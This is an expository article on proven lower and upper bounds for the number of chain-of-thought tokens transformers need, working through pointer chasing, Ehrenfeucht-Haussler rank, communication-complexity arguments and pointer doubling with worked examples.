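# Lower bounds on the number of chain-of-thought tokens transformers need

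## What a reasoning trace is and how its length is counted

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model generates between reading a question and giving its answer. With a trace, models solve problems that they get wrong when they must answer at once. Generating the trace takes time and money because the whole model runs again for every token. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions single tasks that took millions of tokens. Developers would like shorter traces, but for certain tasks, researchers have proved that no model of a given type can answer correctly with fewer than a certain number of tokens, however it is trained. This minimum is a lower bound. A construction showing that some number of tokens is enough gives an upper bound, and when the two agree up to a constant factor,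 the bound is tight.

### One pass, then another

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. A transformer works on tokens, which in practice are words or pieces of words and in the theory are usually single symbols such as 0 and 1. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which applies several attention heads at every position. A head scores the positions available to it, converts the scores into weights, and returns a weighted mix of the vectors at those positions. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. In a model that generates text, the heads at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the next token. *On the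 Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) is a short survey that defines this architecture formally.

One trip from the bottom layer to the top is a forward pass, and it yields one token. To go on, the model appends that token to the text and makes another pass over the longer text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as a recursion. Let $f$ be the function from a text to its next token, and let the dot join two strings. Then

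$$f^0(x) = x, \qquad f^{k+1}(x) = f^k(x) \cdot f(f^k(x)).$$

A trace of $t$ tokens means $t$ applications of $f$ before the application that gives the answer.

Within one forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. A model with 40 layers therefore has 40 rounds of looking up and combining information, however long the question is, and the lower layers can't use a result that first appears in the top layer. If the model writes that result as a token, the next pass takes it in at the bottom and can process it through all 40 layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that because the answer comes out of a single forward pass, any step-by-step computation too long for one pass has to take place in the trace. The paper tested small transformers trained from scratch to multiply strings of elements of a finite group. With a trace, they reached perfect accuracy at every input length.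 When the experimenters erased the trace, accuracy fell to chance.

### Counting tokens

Bounds on trace length use three symbols to describe how the trace grows as the input gets longer. A procedure might, for instance, write exactly $3N + 20$ tokens for an input of length $N$, which is 3,020 tokens when $N$ is 1,000.

- The length is $O(N)$, meaning at most a constant times $N$ once $N$ is large. Here it never exceeds $4N$ from $N = 20$ onwards.
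- It is $\Omega(N)$, meaning at least a constant times $N$. Here it is always above $3N$.
- Since both hold, it is $\Theta(N)$.

The same procedure is also $O(N^2)$, but that is not very informative because $O$ gives only an upper bound. The notation also omits the constants 3 and 20. A lower bound of $\Omega(N)$ rules out traces whose length grows like $\sqrt{N}$ or $\log N$, but because it omits constants too, we cannot use it alone to determine whether an input of 1,000 symbols needs 100 tokens or 10,000.

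Trace length here means the worst case. If $g(x)$ is the trace on input $x$, the quantity to bound is

$$\max_{x:\,|x|=N} |g(x)|,$$

the longest trace on any input of length $N$. Take a model that goes through a list of names one by one until it finds a match. It writes one token when the match comes first and $N$ when the match comes last, and its trace length is $N$. A worst-case lower bound thus leaves room for short traces on many inputs, perhaps on most. What it excludes is a model that solves the task and always keeps its traces short. (Amiri and colleagues also count the tokens of the answer itself. For a yes-or-no question that adds one.)

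### Hard attention, soft attention and precision

Real models use soft attention. A head raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so every visible position gets some positive weight. Many of the proofs concern a simplified model, unique hard attention, in which the position with the highest score gets weight 1 and all others get 0. A fixed rule, such as taking the leftmost, breaks ties. Suppose the input is 0 1 1, a head passes on the bits, and its scores for the three positions are 2, 1 and 0. Soft attention outputs the weighted average of the bits, about 0.33, while unique hard attention outputs the first bit, 0.

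| | Position 1 (bit 0) | Position 2 (bit 1) | Position 3 (bit 1) | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Weight, unique hard attention | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight, soft attention | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

If the third bit changes to 0 and the scores stay the same, the soft head's output drops from 0.33 to 0.24, while the hard head's output stays at 0. A soft head's output depends on every position in the input. If all its scores are equal, it returns the fraction of 1s, which amounts to counting them in a way that a single hard head cannot.

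Multiplying the scores by ten raises the soft weight on position 1 to 0.99995. In this sense hard attention is the limit of soft attention when one score far exceeds the rest. Amiri and colleagues defend hard attention as a simplification because strong proof techniques exist for it and because researchers who look inside trained language models find many heads that concentrate on a few positions. However, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, point out that in earlier hard-attention constructions the gaps between scores shrink as the text grows, so a soft head can imitate them only if its scaling factor keeps growing too. They also see no direct connection between soft attention and *unique* hard attention, and work instead with averaging hard attention, which splits the weight evenly among tied positions.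 With scores of 2, 2 and 0 on the same input, averaging hard attention returns 0.5 and soft attention 0.53, while unique hard attention with the leftmost rule returns 0.

A model can use averages only if its numbers are precise enough to tell them apart. For example, the fraction of 1s among 1,000 bits has 1,001 possible values, and 10 binary digits are enough to distinguish them because they can represent 1,024 values. Log precision is the assumption that each number in the model has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text length, including the trace. Merrill and Sabharwal adopt it because it is just enough to represent positions and sums over positions. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that with a constant number of bits, a head cannot spread its attention evenly over ever longer inputs. Deployed models have a constant number, usually 16 or 8, so on very long texts log precision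 assumes more bits than they have.

### Three circuit classes

Theorists measure what one forward pass can do by comparing it with circuits. A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) states the convention that inputs of different lengths get different circuits. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input length $N$.

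- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs.
- TC0 adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 allows only gates with at most two inputs, but lets the depth grow in proportion to $\log N$.

Every AC0 problem is in TC0, and every TC0 problem is in NC1.

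Majority, the question of whether more than half the bits are 1, takes a single gate in TC0 and is provably outside AC0. Parity, the question of whether the number of 1s is odd, is also in TC0 and outside AC0. A TC0 circuit can compute parity because a majority gate padded with constant inputs can test whether there are at least $k$ ones, for any $k$. The count is odd exactly when it is at least 1 but not at least 2, or at least 3 but not at least 4, and so on. The circuit can run all these tests in parallel, so its depth stays constant as the input grows.

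Permutation composition seems to be harder. The input is a sequence of shuffles of five objects, and the task is to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing them all in order. A circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, taking 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles. This puts the problem in NC1. Barrington proved in 1989 that it is also complete for NC1, as *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) recounts, which means that every other NC1 problem reduces to it. A constant-depth threshold circuit for permutation composition would therefore make TC0 and NC1 the same class.

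Most theorists expect TC0 and NC1 to differ, but nobody has proved it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) lists proving strong lower bounds against general TC0 circuits as a central open problem. An algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP was proved in 2026, but Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), judged that the proof gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes. A lower bound is conditional if it depends on TC0 ≠ NC1 or another unproved conjecture.

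### What a trace adds

Without a trace, a transformer with a constant number of layers and log precision can solve only problems in TC0. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. The hardest part to replace is the averaging in the attention heads, which requires adding up $N$ numbers. Threshold gates can do this in constant depth, so a constant number of layers also has constant depth. Unique hard attention involves no averaging, so AND, OR and NOT gates suffice, and the transformer can solve only problems in AC0. Therefore, if TC0 ≠ NC1, a log-precision transformer cannot compose permutations without a trace. With unique hard attention, this is true unconditionally, and the transformer cannot compute parity or majority either.

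With traces of polynomial length, transformers solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal get this from a more detailed statement. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ be the set of problems that some transformer solves with $t$ trace tokens on inputs of length $n$. Then, ignoring logarithmic factors on the right,

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(t^2 + n^2).$$

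The right-hand inclusion holds because a computer can simulate the transformer pass by pass. The left-hand one holds because a transformer can be built to imitate a Turing machine, the standard model of a step-by-step computer, which moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. Each trace token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's place on the tape, then looks up the token from the machine's most recent visit there to get the symbol it wrote. The construction needs averaging hard attention and two small changes to the standard architecture, one to the masking and one to how the layers normalise their inputs.

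Very short traces add little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer with a trace of $O(\log n)$ tokens can solve only problems that are solvable in logarithmic memory, and they knew of no concrete problem where so short a trace would help. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter upper bound of TC0 for soft attention with log precision at that trace length. The bounds for particular tasks fall in the wide range between logarithmic length and an unspecified polynomial length.

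### Trace length is not running time

A transformer can need far fewer trace tokens than a Turing machine needs steps, so $\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t)$ does not mean that tokens are simply steps of computation. Amiri and colleagues show this with the AND function, which is 1 if all $N$ input bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A Turing machine needs $\Omega(N)$ steps to compute it, since in the worst case it has to read every bit. A transformer needs one attention head and no trace. The head gives a high score to positions holding a 0 and a low score to positions holding a 1. It attends to the position with the highest score, or the leftmost such position if there is a tie, and the bit there is the answer. On 1 1 0 1 it attends to the third position, so the answer is 0. On 1 1 1 1 all the scores tie, so it attends to the first position and the answer is 1.

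The head still computes a score for every position, so the total work has not shrunk, but this happens in parallel within one pass, and trace length counts only passes. Running time on a Turing machine therefore gives an upper bound on trace length but only a weak lower bound. By the right-hand inclusion above, a problem that takes far more than $n^2$ steps needs a trace of at least roughly the square root of the number of steps. For a problem as quick as AND, the inclusion gives no lower bound. AND also shows that a model does not always need about $N$ tokens when every bit matters and a hard head reads one position at a time, because which position the head reads depends on the whole input.

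### Choices that change the count

Papers on trace length make different assumptions about the transformer, and the number of tokens can depend on them.

One assumption is whether the vocabulary is fixed or may grow with the input. Naming one of a million positions in binary takes 20 tokens, but with a growing vocabulary one token can name the position, which lowers the count by a logarithmic factor. Another is whether a single transformer must handle inputs of all lengths or each length may have its own, as with circuits. A third is whether the width, the size of the vectors, is bounded. If it is, and precision is limited, a model eventually runs out of distinct vectors for its positions. Most of the theory also holds the number of layers constant. Brösamle and Eckstein show that if the number of layers may grow like $\log N$, a transformer can run a finite automaton with no trace.

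Brösamle and Eckstein also compare what several constructions need to simulate $t$ steps of a Turing machine. The comparison includes their own construction, Merrill and Sabharwal's, a 2024 one by Li and colleagues, and a 2026 one by Jiang and colleagues.

| Construction | Attention | Layers | Width | Bits of precision | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | averaging hard | constant | constant | $O(\log t)$ | $O(t)$ |
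| Li and colleagues | soft | constant | $O(\log t)$ | constant | $O(t \log t)$ |
| Jiang and colleagues | soft | constant | constant | $O(t)$ | exponential in $t$ |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | soft | $O(\log t)$ | $O(\log t)$ | $O(\log\log t)$ | $O(t)$ |

These are all upper bounds. The exponential entry comes from one construction, and nobody has shown that soft attention of constant size can't do better.

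A lower bound is stronger when its assumptions about the model are more permissive. Amiri and colleagues let the vocabulary grow, allow a separate transformer for each input length, leave the width unbounded and let the feed-forward networks compute any function. They hold only the numbers of layers and heads constant. If even such a model needs $\Omega(N)$ tokens for a task, so does every more realistic model with unique hard attention. An upper bound under the same assumptions is weaker, because a separate hand-built transformer for each length does not give one transformer that works at all lengths, let alone one that training would find.

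## Following a chain of pointers

Imagine a numbered list in which every entry contains the number of an entry, possibly its own. Start at entry 1, move to the entry whose number appears there, and continue for $t$ moves. The task is to report the last number found. If $f(i)$ is the number in entry $i$, the input is the list $f(1), f(2), \dots, f(n)$ and the answer is

$$f^{(t)}(1) = f(f(\cdots f(1)\cdots)),$$

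where $f$ appears $t$ times on the right. Theorists call this $t$-fold composition, or pointer chasing. Here is a list with $n = 7$:

| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in it | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

For $t = 3$, entry 1 leads to 4, entry 4 leads to 2 and entry 2 leads to 6, so the answer is 6. A model that writes each number as it finds it produces the trace 4, 2, 6.

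Ordinary questions can have this form too. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) discuss a prompt containing two facts, that Frédéric Chopin's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas Chopin was born on April 15, 1771, followed by a question about the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. To answer, a model has to apply "father of" and then "birthday of" to the result.

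One token per move is enough to follow a chain. *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) proves that a transformer with one layer and unique hard attention cannot use fewer once the list is long enough, so $t$ moves take exactly $t$ steps. The answer counts as the last step, so 4, 2, 6 is three steps. This lower bound is not obvious, because a single hard-attention head can find a 0 anywhere among a million bits in one pass, and a well-designed head might also have been able to jump ahead in a chain.

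### Guessing from a ranked list

Their proof converts the transformer into a decision tree, a procedure that makes assignment queries about the input, with each query depending on the earlier replies. An assignment is a statement of the form "entry $i$ contains $j$", so a list of seven entries has 49 possible assignments. An assignment query ranks all of them, and the reply is the highest-ranked assignment that is true of the input. If the ranking for the list above begins with "entry 1 contains 1", "entry 1 contains 2" and so on up to 7, the reply is "entry 1 contains 4". The rank of a function is the number of queries that the best decision tree needs in the worst case.

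Ehrenfeucht and Haussler introduced rank in 1989 for functions of bits, while studying how to learn decision trees from examples. Barceló and colleagues extended it to other alphabets. Rank can also be described using yes-or-no questions such as "does entry 4 contain 2?", where only the yeses count. Someone who doesn't know the list can ask whether entry 1 contains 1, 2, 3 or 4, one at a time, get a yes at 4, then ask about entry 4 in the same way, and then about entry 2. On the example this takes twelve questions, with nine noes and three yeses, one for each step. In general, $t$-fold composition has rank at most $t$.

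A hard head in a one-layer transformer performs one assignment query per step. The score it gives to position $i$ depends only on the last token, $i$ and the symbol at $i$, because no earlier layer has combined information from different positions. Once we know the last token, we can compute the score of every possible assignment without seeing the input and sort the assignments by score. The head attends to the position with the highest score, so it finds the first true assignment in this ranking. It may instead attend to a trace token, but we already know those. So $r$ steps reveal no more about the input than $r$ queries do, and a function of rank $t$ needs at least $t$ steps.

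The converse construction turns a decision tree with $r$ levels of queries into a transformer whose $r$-th token is the answer. The vocabulary contains a token for every node of the tree, and the trace records the path from the root. The vector for a symbol at position $i$ has one coordinate for each node $v$, equal to $1 + 1/q$, where $q$ is the rank of the assignment of that symbol to position $i$ in the ranking used at $v$. When the last token is $v$, the head uses this coordinate as its score, so it selects the highest-ranked true assignment. The added 1 makes every input position score higher than the trace tokens. The feed-forward network then combines the node and the reply into the next node.

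Rank therefore exactly equals the number of steps. This doesn't carry over to two layers, because scores in the second layer depend on vectors that already combine information from several positions.

### Why fewer steps fail

To prove that composition has rank at least $t$, suppose that some decision tree computes it with $t-1$ queries. An opponent fills in the list as the queries arrive, keeping a set of forbidden numbers that at first contains only 1. The opponent answers each query with the first assignment in the query's ranking that either repeats an earlier reply or puts a number that is not forbidden into an open entry. In the second case, the opponent declares the assignment true and adds its number to the forbidden set.

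After at most $t-1$ replies, the tree outputs a number $o$. The opponent chooses a number $y$ different from 1, from $o$ and from every number in the replies, and puts $y$ in all the open entries. The replies contain at most $2(t-1)$ numbers, so at most $2t$ numbers are unavailable, and a suitable $y$ exists if $n > 2t$.

The finished list must agree with the replies, so every assignment the opponent passed over must be false. Suppose the opponent passed over "entry $i$ contains $j$". If entry $i$ already had a different number, the assignment is false. Otherwise $j$ was forbidden at the time, and entry $i$ later received either $y$ or a number that was not yet forbidden, so it does not contain $j$.

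The numbers in the declared assignments are all different and none is 1, so a chain starting at entry 1 can't loop among the declared entries. There are at most $t-1$ declared entries, so within $t$ moves the chain leaves them and arrives at $y$. Entry $y$ was open, so it contains $y$ and the chain stays there. The correct answer is therefore $y$, but the tree output $o$.

Suppose $n = 7$ and $t = 3$, and a tree queries entry 1 and then the entry it points to, trying the numbers in increasing order. The opponent passes over "entry 1 contains 1" and declares that entry 1 contains 2. For entry 2, it passes over 1 and 2 and declares 3. If the tree then outputs 5, the opponent fills the rest with 4. The list is 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, and three moves from entry 1 lead to 4. If the tree outputs 4, the opponent fills the rest with 5. A tree that starts in the middle of the list does no better, because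 the proof allows any ranking.

The number of steps depends on the length of the chain, not the length of the list. Three moves through a million entries take three steps, even though the answer could depend on any entry. The trace grows in proportion to $n$ only when $t$ does. In the bandwidth-limited model, only a few bits and a few attended tokens can pass from an earlier part of the text to a later part at each step. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, found that pointer chasing is impossible in this model without a trace, and that the number of tokens it takes also scales with the length of the chain.

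### More heads do not shorten the trace

Barceló and colleagues proved that extra heads don't reduce the number of steps needed. For every $H$ and $t$, a transformer with $H$ heads needs all $t$ steps to follow a chain of $t$ moves once the list is long enough. The one-head result implies only a weaker bound. A transformer with $H$ heads gets $H$ replies per step, and a single head could make the same queries one at a time, so $H$ heads need at least $t/H$ steps. For eight heads and a chain of 24 moves, this bound is only three steps.

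This proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange when each holds part of an input. Alice has the first half of the list and Bob has the second half. To simulate one step of the transformer, each of them names the highest-ranked true assignment in their own half for every head, and the higher-ranked of the two is that head's reply. There are $n^2$ possible assignments, so each message has $H\lceil \log_2 n^2 \rceil$ bits. Alice and Bob alternate who goes first, so the same person sends the second message of one step and the first message of the next. That person can send both together, so $r$ steps take $r+1$ messages.

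In some lists, every entry in the first half points into the second half and vice versa, so the chain alternates between Alice's entries and Bob's. If Alice goes first, $t$ short messages are enough, each naming the next entry. If Bob has to go first and there are still only $t$ messages, his first one is almost useless because he doesn't know which of his entries matters. Duris and colleagues proved in 1987 that, for any fixed $t$, the total number of bits must then grow in proportion to the length of the list.

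If a transformer could follow the chain in $t-1$ steps, Alice and Bob could follow it in $t$ messages, with Bob sending the first, using at most $2H(t-1)\lceil \log_2 n^2 \rceil$ bits. For 32 heads, ten moves and a million entries, this is 23,040 bits. The total grows only like $\log n$, so for long enough lists it is less than what Duris and colleagues showed to be necessary. The theorem does not specify how long the list must be, which depends on both $H$ and $t$.

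### The position of the k-th one

For some tasks extra heads are just as useless, but we can't show this with communication complexity. In an example from Barceló and colleagues, the input is a string of $n$ bits and the answer is the position of the $k$-th 1, or $n+1$ if there are fewer than $k$ ones. In 0 1 0 0 1 1 0, the third 1 is at position 6. $k$ steps are enough because a head can find the first 1, then the next, and so on, which here gives the trace 2, 5, 6.

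With one head they are also necessary whenever $n \geq 2k-1$. Suppose a decision tree uses only $k-1$ queries. For each query, fix a bit to match the highest-ranked assignment that doesn't contradict earlier choices. This fixes at most $k-1$ bits, and every string that agrees with them leads the tree to the same output. At least $k$ bits are still free. Setting them all to 0 gives a string with fewer than $k$ ones, for which the answer is $n+1$, while setting them all to 1 gives a string with at least $k$ ones, for which the answer is a position in the string. The tree gives the same output for both strings, so it is wrong on at least one.

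With many heads, splitting the input between Alice and Bob fails. No matter how they divide the bits, each can send the positions of the first $k$ ones in their own part, and together these positions determine the answer. This takes two messages and about $k \log n$ bits, which is too little communication to produce a contradiction.

The proof for many heads instead uses restrictions, which fix some of the input bits and leave the others free. For any first step with $H$ heads, Barceló and colleagues find a restriction with three properties. First, every head's output is the same however we fill in the free bits, so the first step gives no information about them. Second, at least one bit is fixed to 1. Third, $\Omega(n)$ free bits remain between the first fixed 1 and the next one, or the end of the string if there is no other. The $k$-th 1 of the whole string is also the $(k-1)$-th 1 among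 those free bits, if they contain that many. A transformer that found the $k$-th 1 in $k-1$ steps would therefore find the $(k-1)$-th 1 of a shorter string in $k-2$ steps. Repeating the argument would give a transformer that finds the first 1 in zero steps, which is impossible because the answer depends on the input.

They find the restriction by solving a puzzle about penguins. A line of $n$ penguins stands before $H$ experts, each of whom has ranked them all. We may send some penguins away and give medals to others. An expert is happy if the best penguin still in line, by that expert's ranking, has a medal. The goal is to make every expert happy while leaving $\Omega(n)$ penguins without medals between the leftmost medal and the next. Penguins are positions in the string and experts are heads. Sending a penguin away fixes its bit to 0, a medal fixes it to 1, and a penguin that stays without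 a medal is a free bit. A happy expert is a head whose choice among the 1s no longer depends on the free bits. (A head may rank some 0 higher still, in which case we fix that 0 as well, at a cost of at most $H$ more bits.)

Suppose first that some expert ranks a penguin much higher than its place in line, by at least a certain fraction of $n$. We give medals to that penguin and all those on its right, and send away the penguins on its left that the expert prefers to it. Many penguins remain on the left, and we repeat the argument on them with one fewer expert. If there is no such expert, the top half of every ranking stands in roughly the left half of the line. These top halves overlap so much that some penguin is in all of them. We give that penguin the only medal and send away every penguin that any expert ranks above it. This leaves the right-hand part of the line, somewhat less than half,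 untouched.

This bound depends on hard attention and on having one layer. A soft attention head can average the bits up to each position, and a feed-forward network can compute the number of 1s from that average. A second layer can then attend to the position that holds a 1 and has count $k$. Two layers of soft attention with log precision therefore need no trace for this task, whatever $k$ is.

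### How much one step can carry

Composition takes at least $t$ steps even when each step is large enough to hold the necessary information. The 2025 version of *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer) defines a step as the vector that the layer outputs, which goes back into the model without rounding. The vector may have any dimension, and its entries may have any precision. In the 2026 version, the steps are tokens, but the vocabulary may be as large as the decision tree requires. For seven entries and three moves, the general construction has 120,100 tokens that stand for nodes, each of which encodes all the replies so far.

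A step in this model can therefore contain far more than one number between 1 and $n$, but the transformer still needs just as many steps. Since a step may be an unrounded vector, the lower bound also covers latent steps, which pass on a vector without writing a token, as long as the model has one layer and unique hard attention. The model is limited because the attention head's query is fixed before the pass begins, so the head can't retrieve an entry whose number hasn't yet been found.

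The matching upper bound needs much less room. Barceló and colleagues built a one-head layer that follows the chain using vectors with six coordinates, for any $n$ and $t$. The vector for entry $i$ contains $\cos i$, $\sin i$, $\cos f(i)$, $\sin f(i)$ and $f(i)$ itself, along with one spare coordinate. If the chain is now at entry $c$, the latest step contains $\cos c$ and $\sin c$, and the head gives entry $i$ the score

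$$\cos i \cos c + \sin i \sin c = \cos(i - c).$$

This equals 1 when $i = c$ and is smaller for every other whole number. The head therefore fetches the vector of entry $c$, which includes $f(c)$, and the feed-forward network rearranges the coordinates to make the next step.

### One layer of soft attention

A soft head takes a weighted average over all positions, so its output does not correspond to a single true assignment. The ranking argument therefore no longer works, and lower bounds for soft attention depend instead on how many bits the head's output can hold.

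Let $H$ be the number of heads, $d$ the number of entries in each head's output and $p$ the number of bits per entry. Peng and colleagues proved that one layer cannot compose two functions on $n$ objects if

$$H(d+1)p < n \log_2 n.$$

The proof divides the prompt among three people. Faye knows the function $f$, Grace knows $g$, and Xavier knows the object $x$ and wants to find $f(g(x))$. A head's weighted average is one sum divided by another, and each sum splits into parts from Faye's, Grace's and Xavier's tokens. Faye only has to send Xavier her share of the two sums for each head so that he can reproduce the layer's output, which takes $H(d+1)p$ bits. But she doesn't know $g(x)$, so her message has to work for every possible value of $g(x)$. There are $n^n$ possible functions $f$. If her message has fewer than $n\log_2 n$ bits, two functions that differ at some object $z$ produce the same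 message, and when $g(x) = z$ Xavier cannot tell which answer is right.

For a layer with 32 heads, 128 entries per head and 16-bit numbers, the left-hand side is 66,048 bits, and the theorem applies when there are roughly 5,300 objects or more. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the error rate for randomly chosen functions, which is 16% for this layer with 10,000 objects. The result holds only for a single layer. With a short trace, the model can avoid the problem by writing $g(x)$ and then looking up $f$ at that object.

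For long chains, Peng and colleagues proved that a single soft-attention layer needs $\Omega(\sqrt{n/(Hdp)})$ trace tokens. Again Alice and Bob hold half the list each, and each token costs them two messages of $H(d+1)p$ bits. A trace much shorter than the chain would let them follow it with fewer messages and fewer bits than pointer chasing requires. The proof uses a chain of length

$$K = \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{\frac{n}{Hdp}},$$

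so in this case too the trace has to be proportional to the chain. The chains in question are short, however. For the layer in the example, $K$ reaches 10 only when the list has about 65 billion entries. The factor of 1/100 comes from the proof technique and may be far from the truth, but as it stands the theorem has no force for prompts of the size that people use.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, obtained a sharper count for a related task. The original version of the task has a single hop. Look at the last symbol of a string, find its most recent earlier occurrence, and report the symbol that came right after it. Researchers who study the insides of language models call a head that does this an induction head. In the string

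b a e b c a b e b d e a

the last symbol is *a*. The previous *a* is in sixth place and a *b* follows it, so one hop gives *b*. For a second hop, start from that *b* in seventh place. The *b* before it is in fourth place and a *c* follows, so two hops give *c*. The task $\text{hop}_k$ asks for the result of $k$ hops. This is pointer chasing in which the text itself determines the pointers.

They proved that a one-layer soft-attention transformer needs at least $k$ trace tokens to solve $\text{hop}_k$ on strings of length $N$, unless the product of its width, heads and precision is $\Omega(N/k^6)$. A trace of length linear in $k$ is enough. Unlike the bound of Peng and colleagues, this one loses no constant factor in the number of tokens, but the sixth power restricts it to even shorter chains as $N$ grows. If we ignore the constant in the $\Omega$ and take the same 32 heads, width 128 and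 16 bits, the bound applies to three hops only when the string is longer than about 48 million symbols, and to ten hops only when it is longer than about 65 billion.

### Pointer doubling

With more layers, a transformer can follow a chain in fewer rounds of computation than there are moves. To make eight moves through the list at the start of this section, we can first compute where two moves lead from every entry. Entry 1 leads to 4 and entry 4 leads to 2, so two moves from entry 1 lead to 2. Doing this for all seven entries gives a new list, $f^{(2)}$. Applying the same operation to the new list shows where four moves lead from every entry, and applying it once more shows where eight lead.

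| Starting entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Two moves | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Four moves | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Eight moves | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Three squarings replace eight moves. The last row equals the first because this list forms a single loop of seven entries. Numbers of moves that aren't powers of two can be handled by combining rows, so thirteen moves become eight, then four, then one.

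Squaring takes more look-ups in total, 21 here instead of 8, but a transformer can do all seven look-ups of a row at the same time. Each position attends to the position its pointer indicates and copies the pointer there, so one layer doubles the distance every pointer covers.

A decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, can't look ahead, so entry 1 couldn't fetch anything from entry 4. The pointers in $\text{hop}_k$ always lead backwards, which makes the method work. Sanford and colleagues constructed a decoder that solves $\text{hop}_k$ with no trace, using one head per layer, constant width, log precision and

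$$\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. The first two layers find the most recent earlier occurrence of each symbol and the rest do the doubling. At 40 layers this covers every $k$ below $2^{39}$, about 550 billion, which is more hops than any real prompt could contain. A single layer needs at least $k$ tokens for the same task on long enough strings. The one-layer lower bounds therefore tell us nothing about how many tokens a deep model needs for $\text{hop}_k$.

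Training can find this solution. Sanford and colleagues trained decoders with two to six layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters on strings of 100 symbols from a four-letter alphabet, with $k$ from 0 to 16. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for up to 8 and six for up to 16, and these depths match the formula's threshold. The trained models' attention patterns matched the intermediate pointers that doubling would produce.

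The number of layers probably cannot be much lower, but the proof assumes a well-known conjecture about computers that work in parallel, each with limited memory. The conjecture is that they need a number of communication rounds proportional to $\log N$ to tell a single loop of $N$ nodes from two loops of $N/2$. Sanford and colleagues showed that such computers can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers. If the conjecture is true, $\text{hop}_k$ requires $\Omega(\log k)$ layers when $k$ grows as a power of $N$, up to $\sqrt{N}$, and the width times the number of heads stays somewhat below $k$.

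### Decoders with several layers

Doubling joins up distant parts of a chain before the model knows which part it will need. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a task that prevents a decoder from doing this. The prompt lists $L$ functions $z_1, \dots, z_L$ and a starting value $i_0$, and ends with a query $w = (w_1, \dots, w_{L-1})$. The model has to compute

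$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \quad i_2 = z_2(w_1, i_1), \quad \dots, \quad i_L = z_L(w_{L-1}, i_{L-1}).$$

The functions appear in reverse order, with $z_L$ first. A position in the list for $z_1$ can attend to the list for $z_2$, but the value it needs from that list depends on $w_1$, which comes only at the end. To compose the two functions in advance, the position would have to compute the result for every possible value of $w_1$, and a narrow model cannot store all those results.

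Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with $L$ layers cannot solve this task without a trace if

$$Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is the length of the prompt. This was the first unconditional lower bound for soft-attention decoders with more than one layer. Earlier limits on them assumed an unproved conjecture, like the limit on composing permutations that holds only if TC0 ≠ NC1. For a fixed number of layers, the bound means that the model's size has to grow like some power of the prompt length. One more layer makes an enormous difference, because $L+1$ layers solve the task with a size that grows only like a power of $\log n$.

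The proof introduces a new kind of conversation among $L+2$ players, each of whom holds one part of the prompt. There is one round for every layer. In each round, a player receives messages from the players whose parts come earlier in the prompt, and the length of these messages is proportional to the length of the receiver's own part. The sender may use everything the receiver knows to compose the message but forgets that information immediately afterwards, whereas Alice and Bob remember all they have heard. The forgetting reflects how a decoder works, since a later token can draw on an earlier one but never changes it.

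The functions near the start of the prompt have by far the longest lists, so the players near the end, whose parts are short, can receive only a small fraction of what those lists contain. In each round, Chen and colleagues select a large set of possible values for the earlier functions that all lead to the same messages for the later players, while keeping many different intermediate results possible. After $L$ rounds, the player who holds the query still can't distinguish between versions of $z_L$ that give different answers.

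The argument applies only to decoders. In an encoder, every position can read every other, and Chen and colleagues show that a comparable lower bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits, the kind that define TC0. Encoders are much better at this task because every position can see the query from the start, so doubling works again and $O(\log L)$ layers suffice.

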